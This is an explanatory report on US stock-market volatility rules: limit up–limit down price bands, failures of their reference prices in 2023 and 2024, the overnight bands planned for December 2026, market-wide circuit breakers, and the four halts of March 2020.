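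By 2019 the exchanges were reporting stable prices after reopenings, including during the volatile trading of February 2018. The SEC noted that the exchanges had not yet published a data analysis of the changes, and there had been no day like 24 August 2015 to test the new rules. Under these rules, investors may be unable to sell a stock for much longer than five minutes, which the exchanges and the SEC accepted to avoid reopening stocks at bad prices.

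The exchanges expect price bands to cover overnight trading, from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m., starting on 6 December 2026, under an amendment that the SEC has approved. Trading will not pause automatically during these hours. The bands will stay fixed all night, and a stock that reaches the edge of its band will not enter a limit state. The primary listing exchange can halt a stock if orders keep arriving outside the bands, but the stock then cannot reopen before 4:00 a.m. The exchanges prefer to wait until more buyers and sellers are around before finding a new price.

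### Who gets paused

There were 10,763 trading pauses in 2025, 22.5 percent more than in 2024, and limit states rose by 29.2 percent. The median day had 37 pauses and 313 limit states. The morning of 24 August 2015 alone had about 12 percent as many pauses as the whole of 2025. About 17 percent of the 2025 pauses came in the first 15 minutes of the day, which make up only 4 percent of trading hours.

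The LULD Operating Committee also reports the figures by type of security. The following table sums its daily averages for limit states in 2025.

| Security | Number of securities | Limit states a day | Limit states a day per 100 securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 stocks, $3.00 and above | 1,013 | 20.8 | 2.1 |
| Tier 1 ETPs, $3.00 and above | 1,308 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Tier 2 stocks, $3.00 and above | 4,434 | 251.2 | 5.7 |
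| Tier 2 stocks, $0.75 to $3.00 | 984 | 39.4 | 4.0 |
| Tier 2 stocks, below $0.75 | 268 | 61.6 | 23.0 |
| Tier 2 ETPs without leverage, $3.00 and above | 2,471 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| Leveraged ETPs, $3.00 and above | 293 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Smaller companies' stocks priced at $3.00 or more make up 41 percent of all securities and had about 65 percent of the pauses. The cheapest stocks had the most pauses per stock. The 268 stocks below $0.75 had about seven pauses a day in total, while more than a thousand Tier 1 stocks together had fewer than one.

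Tier 1 stocks are also more likely to leave a limit state without a pause. About one in 50 of their limit states became a pause, compared with one in eight for Tier 2 stocks priced at $3.00 or more. Large companies have more traders watching them, so when a stock suddenly looks cheap, someone is likely to buy it within 15 seconds.

ETPs accounted for 83 percent of the pauses on 24 August 2015 but only about 4 percent in 2025. The committee concluded that the bands do not need recalibrating. However, Tier 2 ETPs without leverage averaged about one limit state a day in 2024 and about eight in 2025, even though the median was zero in every part of the day. A few turbulent days must account for most of the increase, and reopening auctions matter most on those days.

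## When the reference price is missing, wrong or old

A price band protects investors only if it is measured from a price close to what the stock is worth. One morning in 2023, many stocks had no opening price to measure from, and one morning in 2024, a data processor published faulty bands. Overnight trading, which US exchanges plan to begin on 6 December 2026, adds a third problem because its bands will depend on prices that are hours or even days old.

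### No opening price: 24 January 2023

The NYSE normally opens its stocks with an auction, and the auction price becomes the day's first reference price. On 24 January 2023 it skipped the auction in more than 250 stocks, which went straight into ordinary trading. The exchange blamed a manual error in setting up its disaster recovery system. The error reportedly led its computers to treat the trading day as already started.

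The LULD Operating Committee explains that when a stock opens on quotes alone, without a trade, the Plan uses the previous day's official closing price as the first reference price. Before the 2016 amendment, it used the midpoint of the opening quotes, which could be far from any sensible price. A stock worth $40, with a bid of $38 and a stray offer at $90, would have started the day with a reference price of $64.

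If the listing exchange does not open a stock in the first five minutes, the processor averages the prices of any trades made elsewhere. If there have been none, the first eligible trade after 9:35 a.m. becomes the reference price, so one odd trade can set the bands.

The previous close is a good reference price on a quiet morning but a poor one after overnight news. Suppose a Tier 1 stock closed at $60, and good results would have taken it to $66 in the opening auction. Bands based on the auction price would have been $62.70 and $69.30, but bands based on the close are $57.00 and $63.00. Few people who have seen the results will sell at $63.00, so bids collect at the upper band and the stock pauses. The reopening auction can then set the price at $66, about five minutes later than the opening auction should have.

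The damage is greater when orders arrive before the bands are set. The processor cannot set a band until it has a first reference price, and a market order sent before then trades at whatever quote is showing. On 24 January the share prices of large companies such as Wells Fargo, McDonald's and Walmart swung widely within minutes, and trading paused in dozens of stocks. The NYSE later cancelled more than 4,000 trades in about 250 stocks and told its member firms that they could claim for losses under its rules.

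### Faulty bands: 3 June 2024

On the morning of 3 June 2024, Berkshire Hathaway's A shares traded at $185.10, after last closing at $627,400. Even a 10 percent band would have blocked any sale below about $560,000. Barrick Gold and the reactor company NuScale Power also showed falls of more than 98 percent, and trading halted in about 40 stocks.

The processor that covers NYSE-listed stocks published faulty price bands. Its operators said the problem lasted from 9:30 to 10:27 a.m. and that a new software release might have caused it. They ended the problem by switching to a second data centre, which was still running the old version.

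The NYSE cancelled the Berkshire trades made at the absurd prices, but the halt caused a further loss. The A shares did not trade for nearly two hours, and $185.10 still showed as the last price. During the halt, some Interactive Brokers customers sent market orders to buy, apparently expecting to pay close to that price. They paid more than $600,000 a share when trading resumed. The NYSE refused to cancel these trades. Interactive Brokers took over many of the positions and reported a loss of about $48 million.

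Because every venue enforces the same published bands, one faulty software release can remove the protection on all of them at once. The episode also weakens the case for barring exchanges from cancelling clearly erroneous trades while the bands are in force, because cancellation was the only remedy for anyone who sold Berkshire shares at $185.10.

Venues could reduce the risk by rejecting any new band that is far from recent trade prices. They would still need a rule for whether to stop trading or continue without a band after rejecting one.

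### Fixed bands for overnight trading

Several privately run venues already trade US stocks overnight. Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026) names four, including Blue Ocean, and cites an SEC staff analysis that put overnight trading at about 0.9 percent of all share volume. Overnight trading had grown by 359 percent in a year.

Five exchanges have conditional SEC approval to join them: Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X. On 3 December 2026, *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (Walia, 2026) still described the start as scheduled for Sunday 6 December, so there are no results yet. The exchanges and FINRA will publish the first figures in the Plan's quarterly report on the first full quarter of overnight trading.

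The SEC approved the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the Plan on 5 August 2026 to provide price bands for the new session, which runs from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. on Sunday to Thursday nights. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes bands measured from two reference prices. One is the stock's official closing price, and the other is the last sale of a round lot (usually 100 shares) on any venue as of 7:45 p.m.

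lower band = the lower of the two prices − 20 percent

upper band = the higher of the two prices + 20 percent

A stock that closes at $100 and last sells at $104 in the evening therefore gets bands of $80.00 and $124.80, which stay in place all night. National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026) gives 7:30 p.m. as the time of the second price, which is when Blue Ocean takes its own reference price, but the SEC's order and the processor's guidance both give 7:45.

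Each band must also be at least $3.00 from its reference price, or at least $1.00 if the stock closed below $1.00. For leveraged ETPs, the exchanges multiply both the 20 percent and the minimum by the leverage ratio. The table shows the bands for several ordinary stocks.

| Closing price | Last sale at 7:45 p.m. | Lower band | Upper band |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | $104.00 | $80.00 | $124.80 |
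| $100.00 | $70.00 | $56.00 | $120.00 |
| $10.00 | $10.00 | $7.00 | $13.00 |
| $2.00 | $2.00 | none | $5.00 |
| $0.50 | $0.50 | none | $1.50 |

For stocks priced below $15, the $3.00 minimum replaces the percentage. At $3.00 or less, the band extends down to zero, so the stock has no lower limit. The LULD Operating Committee's figures for 2025 include about 1,250 ordinary stocks priced below $3.00, among them the very cheap ones that pause most often during the day. The exchanges wanted to avoid bands only a few cents wide, which would have stopped ordinary trades, but for the cheapest stocks the overnight bands stop only extreme purchases.

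### Why two reference prices

The overnight venues use one reference price. In Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the letter proposing the change, the exchanges and FINRA argue that a single price could be out of date by 9:00 p.m. because companies often publish news after the close.

Using two prices also limits the harm from a bad one. Suppose a stock worth $100 has a mistaken sale at $130 just before 7:45 p.m. Bands measured only from that sale would run from $104 to $156, and nobody could trade at the correct price all night. If the $100 close is also used, the bands run from $80 to $156. A faulty evening price can widen the range, but it cannot exclude a sound closing price.

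The drawback is a looser limit when the evening price is right. If bad results take a stock from $100 at the close to $70 in the evening, a single reference price of $70 gives an upper band of $84, while the amendment gives $120. Someone who mistypes a purchase could then pay up to $120 for a stock worth $70. Nasdaq acknowledges in its letter that the bands may be wider than those on the existing overnight venues but expects little difference on most nights. The exchanges also reduce the risk of such mistakes by generally accepting only limit orders overnight. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will take.

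A stock split can make both reference prices wrong. After a four-for-one split, a share that closed at $100 is worth about $25, far below a band starting at $80. The amendment requires the listing exchange to adjust for such changes. Under separate rules, listing exchanges will also halt a stock from the evening before a split, large dividend, merger or one of several other events until 8:00 a.m. the next day.

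Each stock's primary listing exchange will calculate the stock's overnight bands, and the processors will only publish them, at about 8:55 p.m. The processors are already rebuilding their systems for longer hours and several other rule changes, and the exchanges did not want to add to that work. This seems sensible after the faulty software release in 2024. It also means that a calculation error at one listing exchange would affect only the stocks listed there.

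A stock can still have no band. If its listing exchange sends none, the processor for Nasdaq-listed stocks will not publish one or reuse the previous day's, according to its guidance, *SIP Extended Trading Hours Implementation* (Nasdaq UTP SIP, 2026). Listing exchanges can send corrected bands during the night.

### The dispute over stale prices

On weekday nights, the evening reference price will be more than an hour old when trading starts and more than eight hours old when it ends. On Sunday nights, the newest price will come from Friday evening, so by 4:00 a.m. on Monday it will be more than 56 hours old. The bands will not reflect anything that happens over the weekend.

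The SEC received no comments on the amendment before it was approved. The criticism came at an SEC roundtable on round-the-clock trading on 17 September 2026, where participants were concerned that the restrictions could leave stocks trading at unrealistic values (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*).

Suppose a stock closes at $100, is still at $100 in the evening, and at 10:00 p.m. the company announces news that cuts its value to $60 a share. Nobody can sell below $80, and an informed buyer won't pay that much. Anyone who does buy has probably not seen the news and will pay at least $20 too much. The $80 price may also mislead anyone who uses it to value the company.

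During the day, a trading pause and an auction would deal with this, but overnight the listing exchange can only leave the stock trading inside its bands or halt it for the rest of the night. In *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading* (2025), the exchange MEMX doubted that halts were "necessary or helpful" alongside bands with a fixed reference price. A short halt would achieve little, because the stock would reopen inside the same bands.

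SEC Chairman Paul Atkins told the roundtable that longer hours would let investors react to events more quickly. Fixed bands reduce that benefit on the nights when quick reactions matter most.

The exchanges accept that the bands could restrict price movements to some degree, but they think it is more important to protect against mistaken trades in a thin market. They also wanted rules that traders would find familiar, and the existing overnight venues already use 20 percent bands without pauses. No exchange had traded overnight, so there was little evidence to support a more complicated design.

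According to Nasdaq's letter, the exchanges used data from Blue Ocean to estimate that the bands would affect an average of 0.6 ETPs and 0.4 stocks outside the S&P 500 a day, and no S&P 500 stocks. The affected trading came to less than 0.1 percent of the total.

Blue Ocean already rejects orders more than 20 percent from its reference price, so the exchanges could not tell from its trades how many people wanted to trade beyond that limit. They instead counted activity beyond 18 percent, assuming that orders would bunch up near the limit if many traders wanted to go past it. That is plausible for a gradual fall, but after sudden news a stock may have no trades between 18 and 20 percent, because every seller is asking too much. The average of one security a day is also a poor guide to a night when bad news affects the whole market. On 24 August 2015, for example, 327 ETPs paused.

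The critics are right that the bands can produce false prices, but the evidence so far suggests that this will be rare, and the amounts at stake are small while overnight trading is below 1 percent of volume. The case for the simple rule will weaken if overnight volume keeps growing at near its recent pace.

The exchanges' plans for a second phase would address much of the criticism. They expect to replace the fixed bands with sliding ones. If offers stayed at the $80 lower band in the example, the band would move down, and could keep moving until buyers appeared near $60. The exchanges have not decided how fast it should move. A slow band would leave the false price in place longer, while a fast one would give less protection against a burst of mistaken orders. The exchanges also expect the processors to take over the calculation, and the percentages may become narrower and differ between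 tiers.

The exchanges plan to study the first results in 2027 and propose the second phase in time to introduce it by the fourth quarter of that year. However, the temporary rules have no expiry date and will remain until the replacement takes effect. The original LULD Plan's pilot was meant to last one year but lasted six.

### The hours without bands

The overnight bands will cover seven hours and the daytime bands six and a half. No LULD bands will apply in the other nine and a half hours of the 23-hour trading day, from 4:00 to 9:30 a.m. and from 4:00 to 8:00 p.m. A stock that the bands held at $80 all night could therefore trade at $60 as soon as the overnight session ends.

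The exchanges chose 4:00 a.m. because many companies publish results early in the morning, and they did not want the previous day's prices to restrict trading after that. But trading is thinner in the early morning and evening than during the regular day, and mistaken orders can do damage then too. In MEMX's poll of its members, 74 percent wanted price bands whenever the market is open.

Overnight trades will not count as official last-sale prices either, and the fallback reference price for a stock that opens on quotes alone will still be the previous day's close. If the NYSE skipped its auctions again on the morning after a stock had fallen from $100 to $85 overnight, the day's first bands would be measured from $100, a price 17 and a half hours old.

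## The 7, 13 and 20 percent market-wide halts

The market-wide circuit breakers halt trading in all stocks at once, and they measure a fall differently from the price bands. The rules the SEC approved in 2012 kept the 1998 system's three-level structure but changed almost everything else.

| | Rules from 1998 | Rules approved in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Dow Jones Industrial Average (30 stocks) | S&P 500 (about 500 stocks) |
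| Thresholds | 10, 20 and 30 percent | 7, 13 and 20 percent |
| Reference | Average close in the month before the quarter, with triggers rounded to the nearest 50 points | Previous day's close |
| Recalculation | Every quarter | Every day |
| Level 1 halt | 1 hour before 2:00 p.m.; 30 minutes from 2:00 to 2:30; none after that | 15 minutes before 3:25 p.m.; none after that |
| Level 2 halt | 2 hours before 1:00 p.m.; 1 hour from 1:00 to 2:00; rest of the day after that | 15 minutes before 3:25 p.m.; none after that |
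| Level 3 halt | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |

### The reasons for each change

The exchanges preferred the S&P 500 to the Dow because 500 stocks represent the market better than 30. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, a panel of economists, former regulators and industry executives, said in *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) that the change would also make it easier to coordinate halts with those in the E-mini and SPY, which follow the same index.

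Daily recalculation keeps the percentages accurate. Under the old quarterly calculation, if the Dow averaged 12,000 in the month before a quarter, the first trigger was a fall of 1,200 points. That was a fall of 8.9 percent if the Dow had since climbed to 13,500, and 12 percent if it had sunk to 10,000. The options exchange C2 argued in a Federal Register filing (2011) that daily values would prevent comparisons with stale market conditions. CME Group suggested weekly recalculation instead.

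The exchanges lowered the thresholds because the Dow fell about 9 percent on 6 May 2010 without triggering a halt. They gave less explanation for choosing 7, 13 and 20 percent. The advisory committee had explicitly made no recommendation on the percentages, and James Angel wanted to keep the first threshold at 10. A group of exchange staff and trading firms that later studied the rules thought the industry had, in effect, chosen a compromise between the 1997 triggers, which were too low, and the 1998 ones, which were too high. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concedes that nobody can set such levels with "surgical precision".

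In its *Notice of Filing of Amendments No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2012), the SEC counted 13 occasions since 1962 on which the market had fallen far enough for a Level 1 halt under the new rule, or about one every four years. The count shows that halts would be rare, but it doesn't show how many of the 13 falls needed one. The average also hides clustering, and the first four halts under the new rule came within eight trading days in March 2020.

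More frequent halts are easier to accept if they are short. The advisory committee said the old halts were long partly because the NYSE had needed the time to reopen its stocks. It worried that long halts might add to uncertainty, and suggested a first halt as short as ten minutes. The exchanges chose 15 minutes, arguing that traders now receive information quickly enough to assess a serious fall in that time.

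Shorter halts also let the exchanges stop trading later in the day. A halt that begins just before 3:25 p.m. ends just before 3:40, about five minutes before the exchanges restrict changes to closing-auction orders. When the market closes early, the cut-off for these halts is 12:25 p.m. instead of 3:25.

After the 3:25 p.m. cut-off only a 20 percent fall stops trading, so the market could lose 19 percent in the last 35 minutes without a halt. CME Group, the Managed Funds Association and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association wanted a 13 percent fall after that time to end trading for the day. The NYSE's parent company replied that late falls should be studied during the pilot period, and that a 15-minute halt so late would disrupt the close. That reply did not really address the proposal, which would have ended trading instead of pausing it. But an early close would have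 brought back the problem of 27 October 1997, when firms risked being stuck overnight with positions they could not hedge. The SEC kept the cut-off, noting that the old rules also required a 20 percent fall to stop trading that late.

### The three levels on 12 March 2020

The S&P 500 closed at 2,741.38 on 11 March 2020. The next day's thresholds were 93, 87 and 80 percent of that figure.

| Level | Calculation | Index value | Effect |
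|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,741.38 × 0.93 | 2,549.48 | 15-minute halt before 3:25 p.m. |
| 2 | 2,741.38 × 0.87 | 2,385.00 | 15-minute halt before 3:25 p.m. |
| 3 | 2,741.38 × 0.80 | 2,193.10 | Market closes for the day, at any hour |

One of the data processors publishes these values at 7:00 and 8:00 a.m. From 9:30 it compares them with the index, which it receives every second. On 12 March the index fell below 2,549.48 within six minutes of the open, and trading stopped for 15 minutes.

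The law firm Shearman & Sterling (2020) explains that Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day. If the index had recovered to 2,600 after the halt and then dropped to 2,500, trading would have continued. The next halt would have come at 2,385.00, about 6.5 percent below Level 1. Without this limit, an index hovering around 2,549 could have stopped the market repeatedly. The gap between levels was smaller in 1997, when the second trigger was less than 3 percent below the first. The MWCB Working Group thought this may have added to the selling once trading resumed.

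A Level 3 halt lasts until the next trading day, including the evening session. In 2011 CME Group opposed holding a closing auction after a Level 3 halt because the auction might dislocate prices further. Angel and the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association wanted one, since options traders need it to unwind their hedges and mutual funds need closing prices to value their shares.

Level 3 halts are hard to get right because exchanges can learn about them only from tests. While preparing a test in June 2019, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening the morning after a Level 3 halt. One processor would also have rejected the closing prices that the listing exchanges sent it during the halt. The exchanges and the processor fixed both problems in March 2020, the month in which the market came closest to a Level 3 halt.

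### Stopping stocks, options and futures together

A trader who cannot sell stocks can get a similar result by selling E-mini futures, or by buying put options, which give the right to sell at a set price. If only the stock exchanges stopped, much of the selling would move to futures and options. Firms buying there normally hedge by selling the underlying stocks, and if they couldn't, they would probably bid less or withdraw. If a single stock exchange stopped, its orders could go to another, as happened during the NYSE's pauses in 2010.

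The link also works in the other direction. When E-mini prices drop, trading firms buy the cheaper futures and sell stocks or SPY against them. Selling in futures spread to stocks partly in this way on 6 May 2010. The advisory committee concluded that regulators had to look at the connections between markets as well as at each market.

Once the index reaches a threshold, the processors notify all their subscribers, and each primary listing exchange declares a halt in the stocks it lists, more than 9,000 across all the exchanges. After 15 minutes, the listing exchanges start their reopening auctions. The market-wide rule also allows other venues to resume then, but many must wait under their own rules for new price bands, which in practice means waiting for the listing exchange to reopen the stock.

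The options exchanges halt when the stock exchanges do. In March 2020 this stopped trading in about 900,000 series, each a contract with its own expiry date and price. Under C2's 2011 proposal, options on a stock resume after the stock's primary listing exchange reopens it. If that takes more than 15 minutes from the end of the halt, they can resume once any venue is trading the stock. Options on an index can resume as soon as the 15 minutes are over.

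CME does not subscribe to the processors' feeds, so its staff stop futures trading by hand after hearing the halt announced on a conference call, which the NYSE opens when a halt looks likely. In March 2020 this took about a minute each time, during which traders bought and sold about 4,400 futures and options contracts. On all four days, the NYSE had opened the call before the index had fallen 7 percent, but a crash as sudden as the one in 2010 might not leave time for that.

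Stock index futures used to resume trading at the same time as stocks, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra (2020). Since October 2020, CME has reopened its stock index futures ten minutes into a halt, five minutes before the stock exchanges can reopen. This gives traders a current market price to use when preparing orders for the reopening auctions.

### The overnight limits on futures

E-mini futures trade through most of the night, when the market-wide circuit breakers do not apply, so CME sets its own limits. Until October 2020, the E-mini could not trade more than 5 percent below its reference price overnight. Like a price band, this limit let trading continue at permitted prices but kept the price from falling further, even if sellers would accept less.

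Before three of the four halts in March 2020, the E-mini had reached its 5 percent limit overnight. On 12 March that corresponded to about 2,604 on the S&P 500. Traders could tell that stocks were likely to open sharply lower, but because the futures could not trade below the limit, they could not tell whether stocks would open down 6 percent or 10 percent, or whether a halt was coming.

In October 2020 CME widened its futures limit to 7 percent to match Level 1 and added a second, dynamic limit of 3.5 percent. The MWCB Working Group had also considered matching the two thresholds by lowering Level 1 to 5 percent, but rejected this because of the experience with low triggers in 1997. With the wider limit, traders can see whether futures have fallen far enough to suggest a halt, but not how much further than 7 percent they would fall.

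### A fixed reference and a rolling one

The market-wide thresholds are fixed for the day, so they can halt trading during a slide too slow to reach the moving LULD bands. On 18 March 2020 the S&P 500 started to drop at about 10:45 a.m. and reached Level 1 at 12:56 p.m. Even if the whole 7 percent had come in those 131 minutes, the index would have lost only about 0.05 percent a minute, far less than the roughly 1.6 percent a minute that takes a Tier 1 stock to its lower band.

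Measuring from the previous close also accounts for overnight news. A stock that opens 8 percent lower normally starts the day in the middle of its bands, but a market that opens 8 percent lower has already passed Level 1.

However, because the thresholds are measured from the previous close, they can fail to trigger a halt in a fast crash. If the index rises 2 percent in the morning and then loses 8 percent in ten minutes, it is only 6.2 percent below the previous close, so trading continues. The thresholds also reset every day, so a market that fell 6 percent a day for three days would lose 17 percent without a halt.

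Angel proposed measuring from the opening price and using a trigger based on speed, as the single-stock circuit breakers did. The SEC deferred the idea to the pilot period, and the permanent rules still use the previous close. The main advantage of the fixed reference is that everyone knows the three index values that trigger a halt before trading starts and can see how close the market is to them. With a rolling reference, the thresholds would move during the day, and the exchanges would have to choose a time window that suited every kind of crash.

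### When the index itself is unreliable

The S&P 500 is calculated from the latest prices of its stocks, and trading pauses can make those prices stale. Suppose stocks that make up 10 percent of the index pause at 5 percent below their previous close, although buyers would now pay 25 percent less than that close. The index is then 2 percentage points too high. It might show a fall of 5.5 percent when the market is down 7.5 percent, and the 7 percent halt would come late or not at all.

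The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association proposed an additional trigger for this case, which would have halted the market if at least 25 of the S&P 500 stocks, with 10 percent of the index's weight, were paused or stuck at their lower bands. The NYSE's parent company thought it was too early to choose such thresholds before anyone had seen LULD in operation, and the SEC approved the rules without the trigger. The four halts in March 2020 did not show whether the trigger was needed, because no more than three S&P 500 stocks had paused before any of them.

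The MWCB Working Group considered replacing the S&P 500 index with a traded product such as SPY or the E-mini, but decided against it because one large burst of orders can distort the price of a single product. On 21 December 2020, SPY jumped from about $365 to $378.46 and fell back to $367.50 in less than a second. An index of 500 stocks is much harder to move by accident. But all the index values came from one company, S&P Dow Jones Indices. Although the company calculated the index separately in three data centres, the group saw a single point of failure and asked for a calculation by an independent body. The company said it intended to arrange one.

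### Why a rise does not stop trading

The S&P 500 fell 9.5 percent on 12 March 2020, triggering a market-wide halt, and rose 9.3 percent the next day without one. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the rules permanent, describes the halts as a chance to assess market conditions and systemic stress during extreme declines.

Falls are more dangerous to the financial system than rises. Investors who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell when prices drop, which pushes prices down further, and large losses raise doubts about whether firms can pay what they owe. A sharp rise can force short sellers to buy, but far more investors own shares than bet against them. Single stocks need protection in both directions because a mistyped order can push a price up as easily as down, but such a mistake is much less likely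 to lift the whole index by 7 percent.

### Keeping the thresholds under review

The market-wide rules remained a pilot until 16 March 2022. The exchanges had asked to make them permanent in 2021, but the SEC held back, partly because the proposal included no continuing review of whether the design still suited the market. This was a reasonable worry, given how long the 1988 thresholds had gone unchanged. The exchanges must now send the SEC an analysis within six months of any halt. They must also review the rules after a market fall of 5 percent, even though trading does not stop at that level, and report to the SEC if they recommend a change.

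## The four halts of March 2020

The S&P 500 first triggered the 2012 market-wide rules on 9 March 2020, almost seven years after they took effect, and did so again on 12, 16 and 18 March. Investors had been selling shares since late February as Covid-19 spread. The index had moved by an average of 0.7 percent a day in the first three weeks of February, but it fell 4.4 percent on 27 February and rose 4.6 percent on 2 March, when traders expected central banks to step in.

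In September 2020 the SEC asked the exchanges and FINRA to study the halts. They set up the MWCB Working Group, which had advisers from six firms, including BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley, and reported in March 2021. The exchanges were therefore reviewing their own rules. The table gives the group's figures for the four halts, all Level 1, with falls measured from the previous day's close.

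| Date | Halt began | Reopening began | Index after reopening | Largest fall of the day | Distance from Level 2 | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | Rose to 5.5 percent down | 8.01 percent | 4.99 points | 7.6 percent |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | Rose a little, then fell | 9.58 percent | 3.42 points | 9.5 percent |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | Resumed lower, then rose | 12.18 percent | 0.82 points | 12 percent |
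| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | Fell further, then rose | 9.83 percent | 3.17 points | 5.2 percent |

The three morning halts followed news released while the stock market was closed. Before the 9 March halt, Saudi Arabia announced plans to raise its oil output, and the price of Brent crude fell as much as 30 percent. Before the 12 March halt, global health authorities declared a pandemic. On Sunday 15 March, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero, but investors rushed to sell the next morning. The fourth halt, on 18 March, came after a gradual decline of more than two hours.

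The index came closest to Level 2 on 16 March. It had recovered some of its losses but began falling again with 35 minutes left, after President Trump said that the virus might not be under control until July or August. By then the 3:25 p.m. cut-off had passed, so a 13 percent fall would not have stopped trading.

### Stopping and restarting

All the stock exchanges stopped and restarted trading as the rules intended, although a few trades took place after a halt had begun. In a blog post for the exchange IEX, Connault (2020) found a 100-share trade in eBay on NYSE Arca more than 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq, eBay's primary listing exchange, had halted the stock.

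The options exchanges had more trouble, reporting about 5,000 trades after the four halts had begun and then cancelling them. About 4,800 were on Nasdaq's options exchanges, which have since changed their systems to respond faster. CME did not cancel the futures trades made in the minute or so before it stopped trading. A firm that had bought options in that minute and hedged them with futures could therefore lose the options and be left with unhedged futures.

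Exchanges accept orders during a halt but do not match them, so the best bid can exceed the best offer. Just before trading resumed on 9 March, the best bid on Nasdaq for QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index, was $205 and the best offer was $187. According to Connault, about 25,000 shares on each side overlapped around $193. Quotes like these are a poor guide to the reopening price, so traders need to see how the auction is developing.

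The data processors send almost no updates during a market-wide halt, so only traders who buy the exchanges' own data feeds could follow events as they happened. NYSE Arca published information about its auctions throughout the halt, while Nasdaq began only five minutes before the end. The working group's industry members said such differences between exchanges caused some uncertainty at first, but less once traders had been through one halt.

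Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and according to the SEC all other securities reopened within 30 minutes. Stocks reopened fastest on 18 March. The working group thought this was partly because traders had learned from the earlier halts and partly because all the stocks had been trading that morning and had fallen gradually.

### Halting a market that had barely opened

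The three morning halts came within six minutes of the open, when many stocks had not traded. S&P Dow Jones Indices uses a stock's previous closing price in the index until the stock has its first eligible trade of the day. If half of the index by weight opens 8 percent lower and the other half has not traded, the index shows a fall of only 4 percent.

Connault traced this delay in the 9 March halt. SPY was already down 7 percent at about 9:10 a.m., before regular trading began. At 9:30:01 the index showed a fall of only 3.6 percent, and two seconds later 5.6 percent. By then all 136 index stocks listed on Nasdaq and Bats had traded, but only 200 of the 369 listed on the NYSE, which opens some stocks partly by hand. With up-to-date prices for every stock, the index would have reached the 7 percent threshold at 9:30:01, but trading continued for about four more minutes. When the halt ended,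 28 NYSE stocks in the index still had not traded. The last of them, the property company UDR, first traded at 10:03:44.

A week later, on 16 March, the index's loss passed 7 percent within about a second of the open, although most of its stocks had not completed an opening auction on their primary listing exchange. The likely reason is that S&P Dow Jones Indices had started using prices from all venues after the disorder of 24 August 2015, so a stock could move the index before it had opened on its primary exchange.

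The working group examined whether the early halts had weakened the opening auctions, which normally bring many buyers and sellers together. It found that the combined volume of the opening and reopening auctions on the three mornings was close to that of an average opening auction in January 2020, and took this as a sign that the halts had not driven buyers and sellers away.

The brokerage technology firm Clearpool was less reassured. Its *Observations After a Halt* (2020) reported that the reopening auctions had far less volume than the opening ones. On a normal day, volume in the first minute after the open is about 40 percent of the opening auction's. In the first minute after the halts, it was two to five times the reopening auction's. About 10 percent of stocks also moved 2 to 10 percent, while none moved that much on the regular day used for comparison. Clearpool suspected that many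 brokers' trading programs were not designed for reopening auctions, but thought some traders might also have stayed away out of caution.

Both accounts can be true, because the working group counted the two auctions together and Clearpool looked at the reopening alone. But before the open on the four halt days, SPY traded roughly five to nine times as many shares as on an average January morning, so an auction volume close to January's was small for the demand. The working group also found that the five most active firms in January had a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the opening auctions in almost every category, which fits Clearpool's idea that many other firms were not ready.

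After the morning halts, the price bands paused more stocks for rising prices than for falling ones, which suggests that many reopening auctions had set prices too low. Funds were less likely to pause if their listing exchange widened its auction price limits in steps. NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX did this in March 2020. Nasdaq did not, but has since adopted the method for market-wide halts. Funds on different exchanges may differ in other ways, but this was the first evidence from a market-wide crash to support the reopening rules that exchanges introduced after 2015.

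### The changes that the exchanges considered

In late 2019, before the pandemic was a concern, SEC staff had asked for a task force on market-wide halts. It met ten times between early 2020 and the summer, with about 45 people from exchanges, regulators and trading firms at each meeting. Its members were wary of unintended consequences, so they decided to recommend changes only where they had found a fault. The working group took over the task force's analysis.

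Several members of the task force doubted after 9 March that it made sense to halt trading so soon after the open. They discussed three ways to avoid it:

- The exchanges could start measuring the fall at a later time, such as 9:45 a.m.
- They could use a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes.
- If futures had already shown a 7 percent fall before the open, the exchanges could skip Level 1 and halt trading only at 13 percent.

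The doubters changed their minds after the later halts, and the task force rejected all three ideas. It argued that the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile of the day and that technical problems tend to appear then. It also argued that traders knew the existing rule and a new one would add complexity. The working group agreed, and pointed out that a crash might start with news at 9:29 a.m., leaving traders without the time to prepare that they had in March.

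The argument about sudden news is a good reason not to weaken protection for the first 15 minutes. It does not count against the futures proposal, which would have dropped the Level 1 halt only when traders had already seen a 7 percent fall coming. The practical problem with that proposal was the 5 percent overnight limit then in force, under which E-mini futures could not have fallen 7 percent overnight before any of the three mornings' opens. CME's wider limit would make the proposal easier to carry out, although the exchanges would still need to decide how long futures had to stay at the limit.

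The trading firm Optiver agreed that the halts had contributed to stability but objected to the one on 16 March. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, it complained that there had been two auctions 15 minutes apart and that the halt had delayed trading for no benefit. It wanted the exchanges to measure falls from the opening auction prices, which reflect a large volume of trading. The thresholds could then be narrower, such as 4, 8 and 12 percent.

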